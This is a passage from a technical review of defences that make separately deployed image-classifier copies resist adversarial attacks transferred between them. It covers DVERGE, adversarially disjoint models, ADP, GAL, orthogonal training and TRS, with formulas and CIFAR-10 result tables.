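Models trained on different types of attack are also easy to misjudge. The L∞-trained digit model had an accuracy of 78.1% under L2 attacks by PGD, but an attack that uses only the model's answers cut this to 14.0%. The model's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so small changes to them don't affect the output, and PGD has no gradient to follow. But an L2 attack may change a few pixels by more than 0.3, which does affect the output. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the model still has the weakness but the gradient no longer leads to it.

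### Whether each client should get its own type

Training one model on every type of attack takes more compute than training it on one. Tramèr and Boneh crafted every type of attack for each image and trained on the most damaging one, so the compute needed to craft attacks grew in proportion to the number of types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this compute by covering all the types over the course of training without using all of them at once. If each client's model needs only one type, training it takes no more compute than ordinary adversarial training.

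However, the benefit may be small when there are few types. Suppose a provider gives half its users the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model from the table and the other half the L1-trained one. An attacker and a victim chosen at random have the same model half the time, and the victim's accuracy is then 16.4% or 53.1%, depending on the model. Even if no attack transferred between the two models, so that the other victims kept their full clean accuracy, the average would be 63.1%, compared with 61.1% if everybody had the single model trained on both types. More types would make matches rarer and improve the average, but only if attacks failed to transfer.

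No published study seems to have trained each deployed model on its own type of attack and measured how well attacks transfer between the models. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) comes closest. It compares models for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, one trained on L2 PGD attacks with a budget of 2 and another on a "dual" attack, which allows changes of size 2 to the main object and 20 to the background. The dual-trained model usually resisted attacks crafted on the PGD-trained one. But it had trained with a far larger background budget, so it may have been more robust rather than having different weaknesses.

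Two other studies give a rough idea of how often attacks would transfer between models trained on different attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports an average transfer rate of 21.6% between eight CIFAR-10 defences, which include adversarial training and random transformations of the input. These defences differ in much more than their training attacks, so varying the attacks alone would probably give a higher rate. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained 14 digit classifiers on images altered by different reversible transformations, and a fifteenth on the original images. On average, 49.5% of FGSM examples crafted on the fifteenth also fooled the others.

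An attacker can also mix attack types. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between two types, for example by rotating an image through part of the permitted angle and then adding a weaker L∞ perturbation. This cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained on both types from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A malicious client could mix types to search for one image that fools models trained on different types.

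### Training on examples from fixed outside models

The trainer can vary the model that attacks are crafted on, as well as the type of attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to fix a flaw in adversarial training with single-step attacks. A model can reduce its training loss by bending its loss surface close to each image, so that the gradient there doesn't help the attacker. The model then appears robust to attacks crafted on itself but not to those crafted on other models. Their adversarially trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack crafted on itself and 36.3% under the same attack transferred from an undefended network. When the attacker took a small random step before crafting the attack on the model itself, the error rose to 64.8%.

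Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces a single model. It trains that model partly on adversarial examples crafted on other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. The model being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. For each batch of images, the trainer randomly picks either the model being trained or one of the other networks and crafts the attack on it.

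For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% with ordinary single-step adversarial training to 27.0%. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. The error on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The resulting models still failed against multi-step white-box attacks.

A provider could train each client's model on attacks crafted with a different set of outside networks. In one encouraging result from Tramèr and colleagues, an Inception v3 trained with two outside networks was not vulnerable to attacks crafted on one trained with three. But adding the third network lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, and the researchers concluded that the variety of examples mattered less than crafting them on a separate model. That fits the ARMOR experiment,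 in which copies trained on different adversarial examples, without references, still shared about half their weaknesses.

### DVERGE

In *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the models train together, and each one learns from attacks on the current versions of all the others. The method is for ensembles, but it works by reducing how often attacks transfer between individual models.

It starts with two training images, such as a ship and a dog. The trainer alters the ship slightly so that one inner layer of model j responds to it as it does to the dog:

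$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x) \rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{with } \lVert z - x_s \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the dog, $x_s$ is the ship and $f_j^l(z)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ of model $j$ computes from the image $z$. Ten steps of PGD with momentum find the altered image. It still looks like a ship to a person, but model $j$ will probably classify it as a dog.

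The trainer keeps the label "ship" and uses the image to train every model except j. A model that depends on the same fragile features as model j will also classify the image as "dog", and its high loss pushes it towards other features. DVERGE labels the image with its visible class, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had labelled similar images with the hidden class, so that a new model learned the fragile features.

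Model i trains on the images crafted on all the other models:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}(x'_j,\, y_s)\right]$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the visible image. Suppose there are three models, and model 1 gives the class "ship" a probability of 0.5 on the image from model 2 and 0.8 on the image from model 3. Its loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92, and most of this comes from the overlap with model 2.

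Yang and colleagues first considered training each model to avoid the answer "dog". But a model can always make the probability of "dog" smaller, so this loss has no minimum and training might never converge. Rewarding the answer "ship" instead gives the loss a minimum of zero. It also makes separate training on clean images unnecessary at this stage, because the altered ship image is so close to the original.

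Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train every model on clean images in the usual way.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick one layer at random.
3. For each batch, draw a second batch to serve as the visible images, and craft one altered version of it on each model.
4. Update each model once, using the altered batches from all the other models.
5. Repeat from step 3 with the updated models, and pick a new layer on the next pass.

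The models in DVERGE all keep changing, so each must do more than avoid the weaknesses that another had at the start. But training does not reward a model for resisting attacks on itself. The model can replace one set of fragile features with another, which explains how DVERGE keeps clean accuracy high.

### How well DVERGE blocks transfer

Yang and colleagues tested sets of ResNet-20 models, which are small image networks, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every model in the set classified correctly. Each attack used 50 steps of PGD with five random starts and an L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. In a set of three DVERGE models, between 3% and 6% of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP, which trains the models to differ in their less likely answers, and above 80% for the worst pair of GAL models, which are trained to have gradients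 that point in different directions.

The result depends on the budget used to craft the training images. With three models, raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.07 lowered transfer rates from 8–10% to 3–6%. With five models and a budget of 0.07, most pairs also shared fewer weaknesses, but 79% of attacks crafted on the second model fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred the other way. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and used a budget of 0.05 for their larger sets. In an ensemble, the three other models can outvote such a pair. But if each model goes to a different client, the client with the fourth model has little protection against attacks crafted by the client with the second.

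The next table gives the percentage accuracy of whole ensembles under an L∞ budget of 0.03. For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues crafted 30 versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Training method | Models | Clean | Transferred from undefended ensembles | Transferred from DVERGE ensembles | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
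| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

An attacker who knows the defence can train their own DVERGE models and use them as surrogates. This roughly halves the accuracy that remains when the surrogates are undefended models. Malicious clients could do the same, and could also use the model they received as a surrogate. The low transfer rate between single models does not measure how often this kind of attacker would succeed.

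Adding ordinary adversarial training gives each model some resistance of its own. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination has higher clean accuracy and slightly better resistance to transferred attacks, but it is weaker when attackers have full access to the model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a small network that learns more robust features has less room for varied fragile ones. A provider who expects some users to share a model might prefer plain adversarial training.

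### Adversarially disjoint models

Abdelnabi and Fritz designed their method for separate copies of a model. The copies also train jointly on one central dataset, but the loss penalises the damage that an attack on one copy does to another. This makes their method the closest centralised counterpart to giving each client its own adversarial training.

The joint loss starts with the usual classification losses, summed over all n models. A second term adds up the cosines of the angles between the models' gradients, so that training turns the gradients apart. The most important part is a penalty on transfer:

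$$L_{\text{transfer}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\bigl(L_i(x + \varepsilon_1 \nabla_x L_j,\; y) - L_i(x, y),\; 0\bigr)$$

For each ordered pair of models (i, j), the trainer moves the image along model j's gradient and measures how much model i's loss rises. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.5, the pair adds 1.3 to the penalty. If the loss falls, the pair adds nothing, because the trainer doesn't need to reward a model for doing better on altered images than on clean ones.

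A similar term imitates L∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so training can't improve a loss that depends on it. Abdelnabi and Fritz replace it with tanh, a smooth curve that also runs from −1 to 1. The classification loss has a weight of 1, and the other three terms each have a weight of 0.5.

Training can reduce the penalty in two ways. Model i can learn to give the right answer on the altered image, as in ordinary adversarial training on outside examples. Model j can also change its gradient so that an attack that follows it harms only model j. Ensemble adversarial training allows only the first, because its outside models are fixed.

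The transfer penalties help more than the angle term, but using both works better than either alone. In tests with three models under seven steps of PGD, accuracy on transferred attacks was 21% with the angle term alone, 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% with both. With the angle term alone, accuracy rose to between 30% and 40% early in training and then fell, even though the angle between the models' gradients kept growing, probably because the angle predicts transfer only for small changes to the input. Training worked best when the angle term was used for about eight passes through the data and then dropped.

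Abdelnabi and Fritz compared their CIFAR-10 models with networks they had adversarially trained separately from different random starting points. They used 11 attack settings, from single-step attacks to Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for a small change that produces a wrong answer with a chosen level of confidence. The next table gives percentage accuracy for four of these settings. "Transferred" is the average over attacks between different models, and "whole set" also includes attacks on the victim's own model.

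| Attack | Adversarially trained, 3 models: transferred | Whole set | Disjoint, 3 models: transferred | Whole set | Disjoint, 8 models: transferred | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step after a random step | 74.9 | 73.3 | 95.8 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 82.8 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 59.0 | 54.5 | 95.8 | 63.9 | 89.9 | 78.7 |
| Momentum, 20 steps | 34.4 | 30.7 | 96.2 | 64.1 | 83.7 | 73.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 8.3 | 7.0 | 89.5 | 59.7 | 79.1 | 69.2 |

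Clean accuracy was 85.2% for the adversarially trained set. It was 94.1% for three disjoint models, the same as for an undefended network, and 93.5% for eight. Three models trained with ADP kept only 51.1% accuracy under 20 steps of transferred PGD and 47.4% under the momentum attack.

The last two rows exaggerate the advantage over adversarial training. Twenty steps of the momentum attack can produce a total change of 0.062, twice the stated budget, because the published formula has no projection to limit the total. This probably explains why the adversarially trained set fell from 61.4% after 10 steps to 34.4% after 20, while extra PGD steps made little difference. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed L∞ budget. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 brightness levels gives no assurance against larger changes, so PGD gives the fairer comparison.

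Even under PGD, the averages combine two different outcomes, one for users who have the attacker's model and one for users who don't. In the table, an adversarially trained model keeps about 45% accuracy when the attacker has the same model, while a disjoint model keeps none. The whole-set average for disjoint models is therefore the transferred accuracy multiplied by (n − 1)/n, the share of victims with a different model. Because this share grows with n, the average under PGD rises from 63.9% with three models to 78.7% with eight, even though each model becomes easier to attack from the others. Results also vary more between pairs of models in larger sets. Under the high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack, the standard deviation between pairs was 2 percentage points with three models and 19 with eight.

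Transfer stays low at budgets that break a single adversarially trained model. Under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of about 30 brightness levels, sets of five and seven disjoint models had whole-set accuracies of 45.9% and 43.0%. Abdelnabi and Fritz leave open whether disjoint models could also resist attacks aimed directly at them. DVERGE's results with added adversarial training suggest that they could to some extent, with some loss of clean accuracy.

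### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies the weight of each training image instead of the attack. Its method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, averages the outputs of three models and trains all of them on adversarial examples crafted on the whole ensemble. If two models disagree about an image, the third can decide the result, so the method gives those images more weight when training the third model.

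When model a trains, each altered image $\tilde{x}$ has the weight

$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde{x}) - h_c(\tilde{x})|}$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the other two models give to the correct class, and μ sets how much disagreement counts. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a weight of 33, while 0.9 and 0.8 give only 1.6. The weight multiplies a penalty on the difference between model a's answers to the clean and altered versions of the image. A similar weighted term, with a factor λ, encourages correct answers on clean images.

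On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-20 networks trained with the new method reached 85.7% accuracy on clean images and 51.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. FASTEN, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 81.2% on clean images and 47.7% under AutoAttack, and DVERGE reached 85.4% and 44.3%. On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 27.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.3% for FASTEN. Giving more weight to clean images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.1% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.7%.

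Little of this improvement comes from the disagreement weights. Li and colleagues' baseline, without either of the added penalties, had an accuracy of 56.4% under 20 steps of PGD, five points above FASTEN. Adding the two penalties without the weights raised this to 58.4%, and adding the weights raised it to 59.3%. The method also does nothing to make the models fail on different inputs, and training them all on the same adversarial examples may make them fail on the same ones. Li and colleagues report that attacks transferred less often between their models than between models trained with earlier methods, but this could be because each model was more robust. The results are stronger evidence that the method improves an ensemble than that it would protect clients who are each given a different model.

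### Why training cost grows with the number of pairs

All the joint methods have been tested on small sets of models. Li and colleagues stopped at four models because computation and training time rose significantly. Yang and colleagues needed 10.5 hours on one graphics processor to train three small DVERGE networks, compared with one hour for ordinary training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

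In DVERGE, crafting the altered images takes ten steps per model, so the crafting work grows in proportion to the number of models. But each of the N models then trains on images from the other N − 1. Each batch therefore takes N(N − 1) training passes, which is six with three models, 56 with eight and 9,900 with 100.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's transfer penalties have the same structure, and each must be computed in both directions for every pair of models. Three models require 12 penalty terms per step, five require 40 and eight require 112. All the models also have to fit in memory together. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained five models with every term included, the losses fluctuated, and the models were less accurate and easier to attack than a set of four. The table shows the results for two alternatives against transferred attacks made with seven steps of PGD.

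| Training | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at every step | 4 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| All pairs at every step | 5 | 91.3 | 87.9 |
| Add a fifth model, keep the first four fixed | 5 | 90.5 | 88.7 |
| Three random models at every step | 5 | 93.7 | 95.1 |

Adding models one at a time would have been the cheapest way to serve new customers, but it worked less well, probably because training could no longer adjust the gradients of the four fixed models to suit the fifth. Choosing three models at random for each step solved the problem for sets of five to eight models, since no step handled more than three pairs.

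Random sampling reduces the computation in each step, but the number of pairs still grows with the number of models. With n models, the chance that a particular pair is among the three chosen is 6/(n(n − 1)), which is 30% for five models and 11% for eight. With 1,000 models, a given pair would come up about once in 166,500 steps, while the whole training run for eight models took about 87,000. Training every pair as often as in the set of eight would take roughly 18,000 times as many steps.

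Most pairs in a large set might need less training, because a model that resists attacks from many others may also resist new ones. The results for five to eight models support this only weakly, because accuracy under 20 steps of transferred PGD fell from 93.8% to 89.9% as the set grew, even with longer training. ARMOR avoids the pairwise computation because its loss compares each copy only with its own reference.

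## Penalising similarity between models during training

DVERGE and adversarially disjoint models become different because each model trains to resist attacks that work on the others. A trainer can also add a measure of the models' similarity to the training loss as a penalty, called a diversity loss. The simplest of these methods, ADP, compares the probabilities that models give to wrong classes. GAL, orthogonal training and TRS compare the models' gradients, and TRS also keeps the gradients small near each image.

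### ADP: spreading out the wrong answers

Accurate models must agree on the correct class, but they can divide the remaining probability differently. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this freedom in adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. For example, two models might both give a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog", while one gives most of the rest to "cat" and the other to "truck". Pang and colleagues expect an attack that pushes the first model towards "cat" to work less well on the second.

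ADP takes each model's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales the list to a length of 1. The scaled lists form the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, and the diversity of the models on that image is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\left(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\right)$$

This is 0 if two models have the same list and 1 if all the lists are perpendicular. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and two models give the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Their wrong-class lists are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.8, so

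$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36$$

If the models instead gave (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), the determinant would be 1.

The full training loss for K models is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\mathrm{ce}}(F^k) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\mathcal F) \;-\; \beta \log(\mathrm{ED})$$

where $F^k$ is the list of probabilities from model k, $\mathcal F$ is the average of these lists, and α and β are weights. $H(\mathcal F) = -\sum_j \mathcal F_j \log \mathcal F_j$ is the entropy of the average, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly over the classes.

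The determinant does not work without the entropy term, because it depends only on the directions of the lists and not on how much probability they contain. If "cat" is the only wrong class to which a model gives any probability, its scaled list is the same whether that probability is 0.002 or 0.3. Pang and colleagues prove that, with α = 0, the best solution is for every model to give the correct class a probability of 1, as if there were no penalty. The entropy term makes the models leave some probability for the wrong classes. With three models, ten classes and α = 2, their formula gives the correct class an ideal probability of about 0.59, and each model divides the other 0.41 among three wrong classes of its own.

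Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked each ensemble as a whole with ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels, accuracy was 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble and 30.4% with ADP. The entropy term alone raised it to 26.8%, so the determinant contributed only a small part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, with half that budget, ADP raised accuracy from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the larger number of classes, which leaves very little probability for each wrong one.

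These ensembles had no adversarial training. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 0.02, PGD adversarial training alone gave 32.8% accuracy under PGD attack, and adding ADP raised this to 36.2%.

ADP suits an ensemble better than a set of separate copies. If one model classifies an altered photograph of a dog as a cat and another classifies it as a truck, the two errors partly cancel out in the ensemble's average. But if the models belong to different clients, both clients get a wrong answer. ADP also limits the number of copies. A ten-class problem has nine wrong classes, so at most nine lists can be perpendicular to one another, and with ten or more models the determinant is always zero.

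### GAL: turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise the alignment of the models' input gradients, which determines how much of an attack's damage carries over when the change to the image is small. They want to lower the highest cosine between any two models' gradients. A maximum is hard to train on because it depends on one pair at a time, so they replace it with a smooth approximation called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

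$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\bigl(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\bigr)$$

The training loss is the models' average classification loss plus λ times GAL, with λ = 0.5 in the experiments.

The approximation is loose because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Three models with identical gradients have a GAL of 2.10, and three with perpendicular gradients have 1.10. If two models have identical gradients and the third has the opposite gradient, GAL is 1.24, almost as low as for perpendicular gradients. Training can therefore lower the loss while leaving one pair of models very similar.

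GAL also requires a change to the networks' activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is zero for all negative values, so the input gradient contains many zeros. The products that make up the cosine between two models' gradients are then often zero too, and training gets no signal about how to make the gradients point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead use leaky ReLU, which gives negative values a small, non-zero slope.

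The experiments used ensembles of five models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with attacks crafted on a separately trained ensemble with the same architectures. The table shows percentage accuracy for five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of the momentum attack. Ensemble adversarial training used a single outside model.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
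| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 66.5 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 74.1 | 47.4 |

GAL gave a large improvement at the smaller budget, but ensemble adversarial training alone gave better robustness and higher accuracy on clean images. Combining the two gave the best robustness. Kariyappa and Qureshi also found fewer perpendicular attack directions against a GAL ensemble than against an ordinary one. They did not measure how often attacks transferred from one member to another.

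### Orthogonal models: one pair at a time

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, apply a related idea to a single model. They train an ordinary reference model, fix its parameters, and then train a new model with the same architecture to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(x,y) + \gamma \cos(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{new}}, \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

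As published, the formula would reward opposite gradients more than perpendicular ones, but the measured cosines ended up just above zero. The training uses no adversarial examples and doesn't require a particular activation function.

The next table compares an ordinary retrained network with an orthogonal one on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is measured on clean images, and the cosine is between the gradients of the new model and the reference model.

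| Network | Cosine: ordinary | Cosine: orthogonal | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.383 | 0.007 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 91.4 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 92.5 | 87.0 |

Jalwana and colleagues also tested transferred momentum attacks with ε = 0.05. They report that, compared with ordinary retraining, orthogonal training increased robustness by 55.8% for VGG-11, but by only 22.4% for ResNet-20 and 17.4% for ResNet-32. They suggest that the ResNets benefit less because their skip connections, which carry information past some layers, help attacks to transfer.

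Another possible reason is that the gradients of two ordinary ResNet-20s were already about 82 degrees apart, which left little alignment to remove. The angle at the original image also does not seem to decide whether attacks transfer. If it did, ordinary ResNets would already be fairly safe from one another, but Li, Gao and Wang measured a transfer rate of 91.5% between two ordinary ResNet-50s.

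Jalwana and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The cosine fell from 0.522 to 0.012, and clean accuracy fell from 58% to 55%. Training took about 70 hours instead of about three. The orthogonal model also resisted attacks crafted on three other architectures better than an ordinary VGG-16 did, although training compared it only with the reference model.

Comparing each copy with a single reference model would not be enough to protect many clients from one another, because two copies can both have gradients perpendicular to the reference's and still have the same gradient. A provider would have to compare each new copy with every earlier one, and the experiments do not cover this.

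### When perpendicular gradients fail

*TRS* (2021) explains why a small cosine between two models' gradients at the original image is not enough to stop attacks from transferring. The models' decision boundaries can zigzag very close together while being perpendicular almost everywhere. An attack that crosses one boundary then needs to go only a little further to cross the other.

For example, suppose an attacker moves an image along model A's gradient, which keeps the same direction throughout. At the original image, model B's gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to this direction, so B's loss hardly changes at first. But after a move of distance $u$, B's gradient has gained a component of $16u$ in the direction of the attack. At a distance of 0.5, this component is 8, so the two gradients are only about 7 degrees apart. B's loss has risen by 2, even though the gradients started out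 perpendicular.

The number 16 measures how quickly B's gradient changes. *TRS* calls a model β-smooth if moving the image a distance $d$ never changes the gradient by more than $\beta d$. If B is β-smooth, a perturbation of size ε perpendicular to its original gradient can raise its loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. With ε = 0.5, this limit is 2 for β = 16 and 0.125 for β = 1.

### The TRS bounds on transfer

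The theorems in *TRS* count an attack as transferred if both models classify the original image correctly and get the altered one wrong. For an attack with an L2 budget of ε, the upper bound on the probability of transfer is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_A + \xi_B}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\overline S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong class on a clean image. $G$ is the maximum gradient length, and $\overline S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients on any image. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. It means that attacks rarely transfer between accurate models whose gradients are short, change slowly and never align closely.

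Suppose both average losses are 0.05, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3, ε is 0.5 and $G$ is 2. With β = 1, the bound is 13% if the gradients can align perfectly and 10% if they never get closer than perpendicular. Raising β to 4 in the perpendicular case increases the bound to 34%. The angle matters less than the other quantities because going from aligned to perpendicular gradients only reduces the expression in large brackets from 2 to 1.71.

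The 13% figure also applies to two identical models, for which a transfer attack is the same as a white-box attack, so even an attack on the model itself would rarely succeed at this budget. TRS concludes that smooth models with perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer, but its theorem mostly covers attackers too weak to fool either model.

The lower bound, for attacks crafted on A and used against B, is

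$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\eta_A+\eta_B) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_A(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_B} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_B}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline S}$$

where α is now the probability that the attack fails on A, $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients. The constants $c_A$ and $c_B$ estimate how far an image must move along each model's gradient before the model gets it wrong. $c_A$ is the smallest such distance over all images and $c_B$ the largest, with an allowance for how quickly the gradients change. The formula expresses the idea that a reliable attack on one accurate model should also work on another whose gradients always point in nearly the same direction.

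However, the bound is uninformative even for two identical models. In that case, $c_A$ can't be larger than $c_B$, because $c_A$ is a minimum and $c_B$ a maximum. The first fraction is then at least 1 and the bound is zero or less, although every successful attack transfers between identical models. The formula therefore shows how alignment is related to transfer, but not how much transfer to expect.

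Another result in *TRS* limits how much accurate models can differ, whatever their gradients. If two classifiers each get at most 5% of clean images wrong, and the attack makes no set of images more or less likely by more than 10 percentage points, the classifiers disagree on at most 20% of the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples probably don't meet the second condition, because their perturbations make them statistically easy to tell from clean images.

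### Training with TRS

The training method is called transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training. For each pair of models i and j, it adds the following penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(\nabla_x L_i, \nabla_x L_j)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_\infty \le r}\left(\lVert \nabla_{\hat x} L_i\rVert_2 + \lVert \nabla_{\hat x} L_j\rVert_2\right)$$

TRS penalises the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the models' gradients, so perpendicular gradients are the best outcome. GAL would reward opposite gradients, which TRS argues would make the models contradict each other rather than just differ.

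The second part of the penalty uses PGD to search within a distance $r$ of the image for the point where the two models' gradients are longest, and training then shortens them there. Smoothness depends on how quickly a gradient changes, which is hard to penalise directly, so TRS penalises gradient length as a substitute. Shorter gradients also make each model harder to attack on its own, so some of the benefit of TRS may come from stronger individual models rather than from differences between them.

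The experiments tested TRS on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full access to the ensemble. PGD took 50 steps. The fourth and fifth rows show reduced versions of TRS.

| Training | FGSM, budget 0.02 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
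| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perpendicular, and short at the image itself | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The row for perpendicular gradients alone fits the numerical example. Against FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient at the original image, the ensemble keeps 56.1% accuracy. PGD, which can follow the gradient as it changes, reduces accuracy to zero with half the budget. Abdelnabi and Fritz found a similar result with separate copies: the angle term alone left only 21% accuracy under transferred attacks. Shortening the gradients at the image helps, but shortening them in the area around it helps much more.

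At large budgets, TRS was also the most robust method in the comparison against attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, it kept over 25% accuracy while the others fell below 6%. In a separate test with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10, each TRS member remained vulnerable to attacks on itself, but these attacks seldom transferred to the other members. Among the earlier methods, only DVERGE also had low transfer.

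The results in the table do not include adversarial training, which made TRS even more robust when the researchers added it. Ordinary adversarial training is also a strong alternative. In tests by Yang and colleagues, who developed DVERGE, an ensemble of three adversarially trained ResNet-20s had 59.2% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.02, but only 77.2% accuracy on clean inputs.

### Why later tests found more transfer

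Pang and colleagues reported that ADP significantly reduced the transfer of attacks between members of an ensemble. Yang and colleagues later found that 60% to 70% of attacks still transferred between ADP members, and that over 80% transferred between two of the three models in a GAL ensemble.

For ADP, the main reason seems to be the strength of the attack. Pang and colleagues used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could cover the full budget only if it moved the same way at every step. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps of twice that relative size and restarted the attack from five random points. Their white-box results for ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters:

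| Attack | Ordinary, budget 0.01 | ADP, budget 0.01 | Ordinary, budget 0.02 | ADP, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 23.4 | 48.4 | 6.6 | 30.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

An ordinary ensemble has no defence, so its 23.4% accuracy in the first row suggests that the shorter attack missed many adversarial examples. ADP's scores in the TRS tests, which also used 50 steps, were nearly the same as the low scores Yang and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues also saw a sign of gradient masking in ADP. White-box attacks should be at least as effective as transferred ones, but with eight models and a budget of 0.02, they left accuracy at 4.9%, while transferred attacks reduced it to 0.4%.

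The claims about transfer can also be reconciled, because Pang and colleagues compared ADP with ordinary training. Transfer could have fallen relative to that baseline and still been high.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL by attacking the combined answer of five models from outside, whereas Yang and colleagues used one member of an ensemble to attack another. When Yang and colleagues also attacked whole ensembles from outside, an ensemble of three GAL models kept 39.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, compared with 0% for ordinary models. GAL therefore protected the ensemble, even though two of its members shared most of their weaknesses. GAL's loose formula may explain why those two members remained so similar after training.

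### Giving each client one of the models

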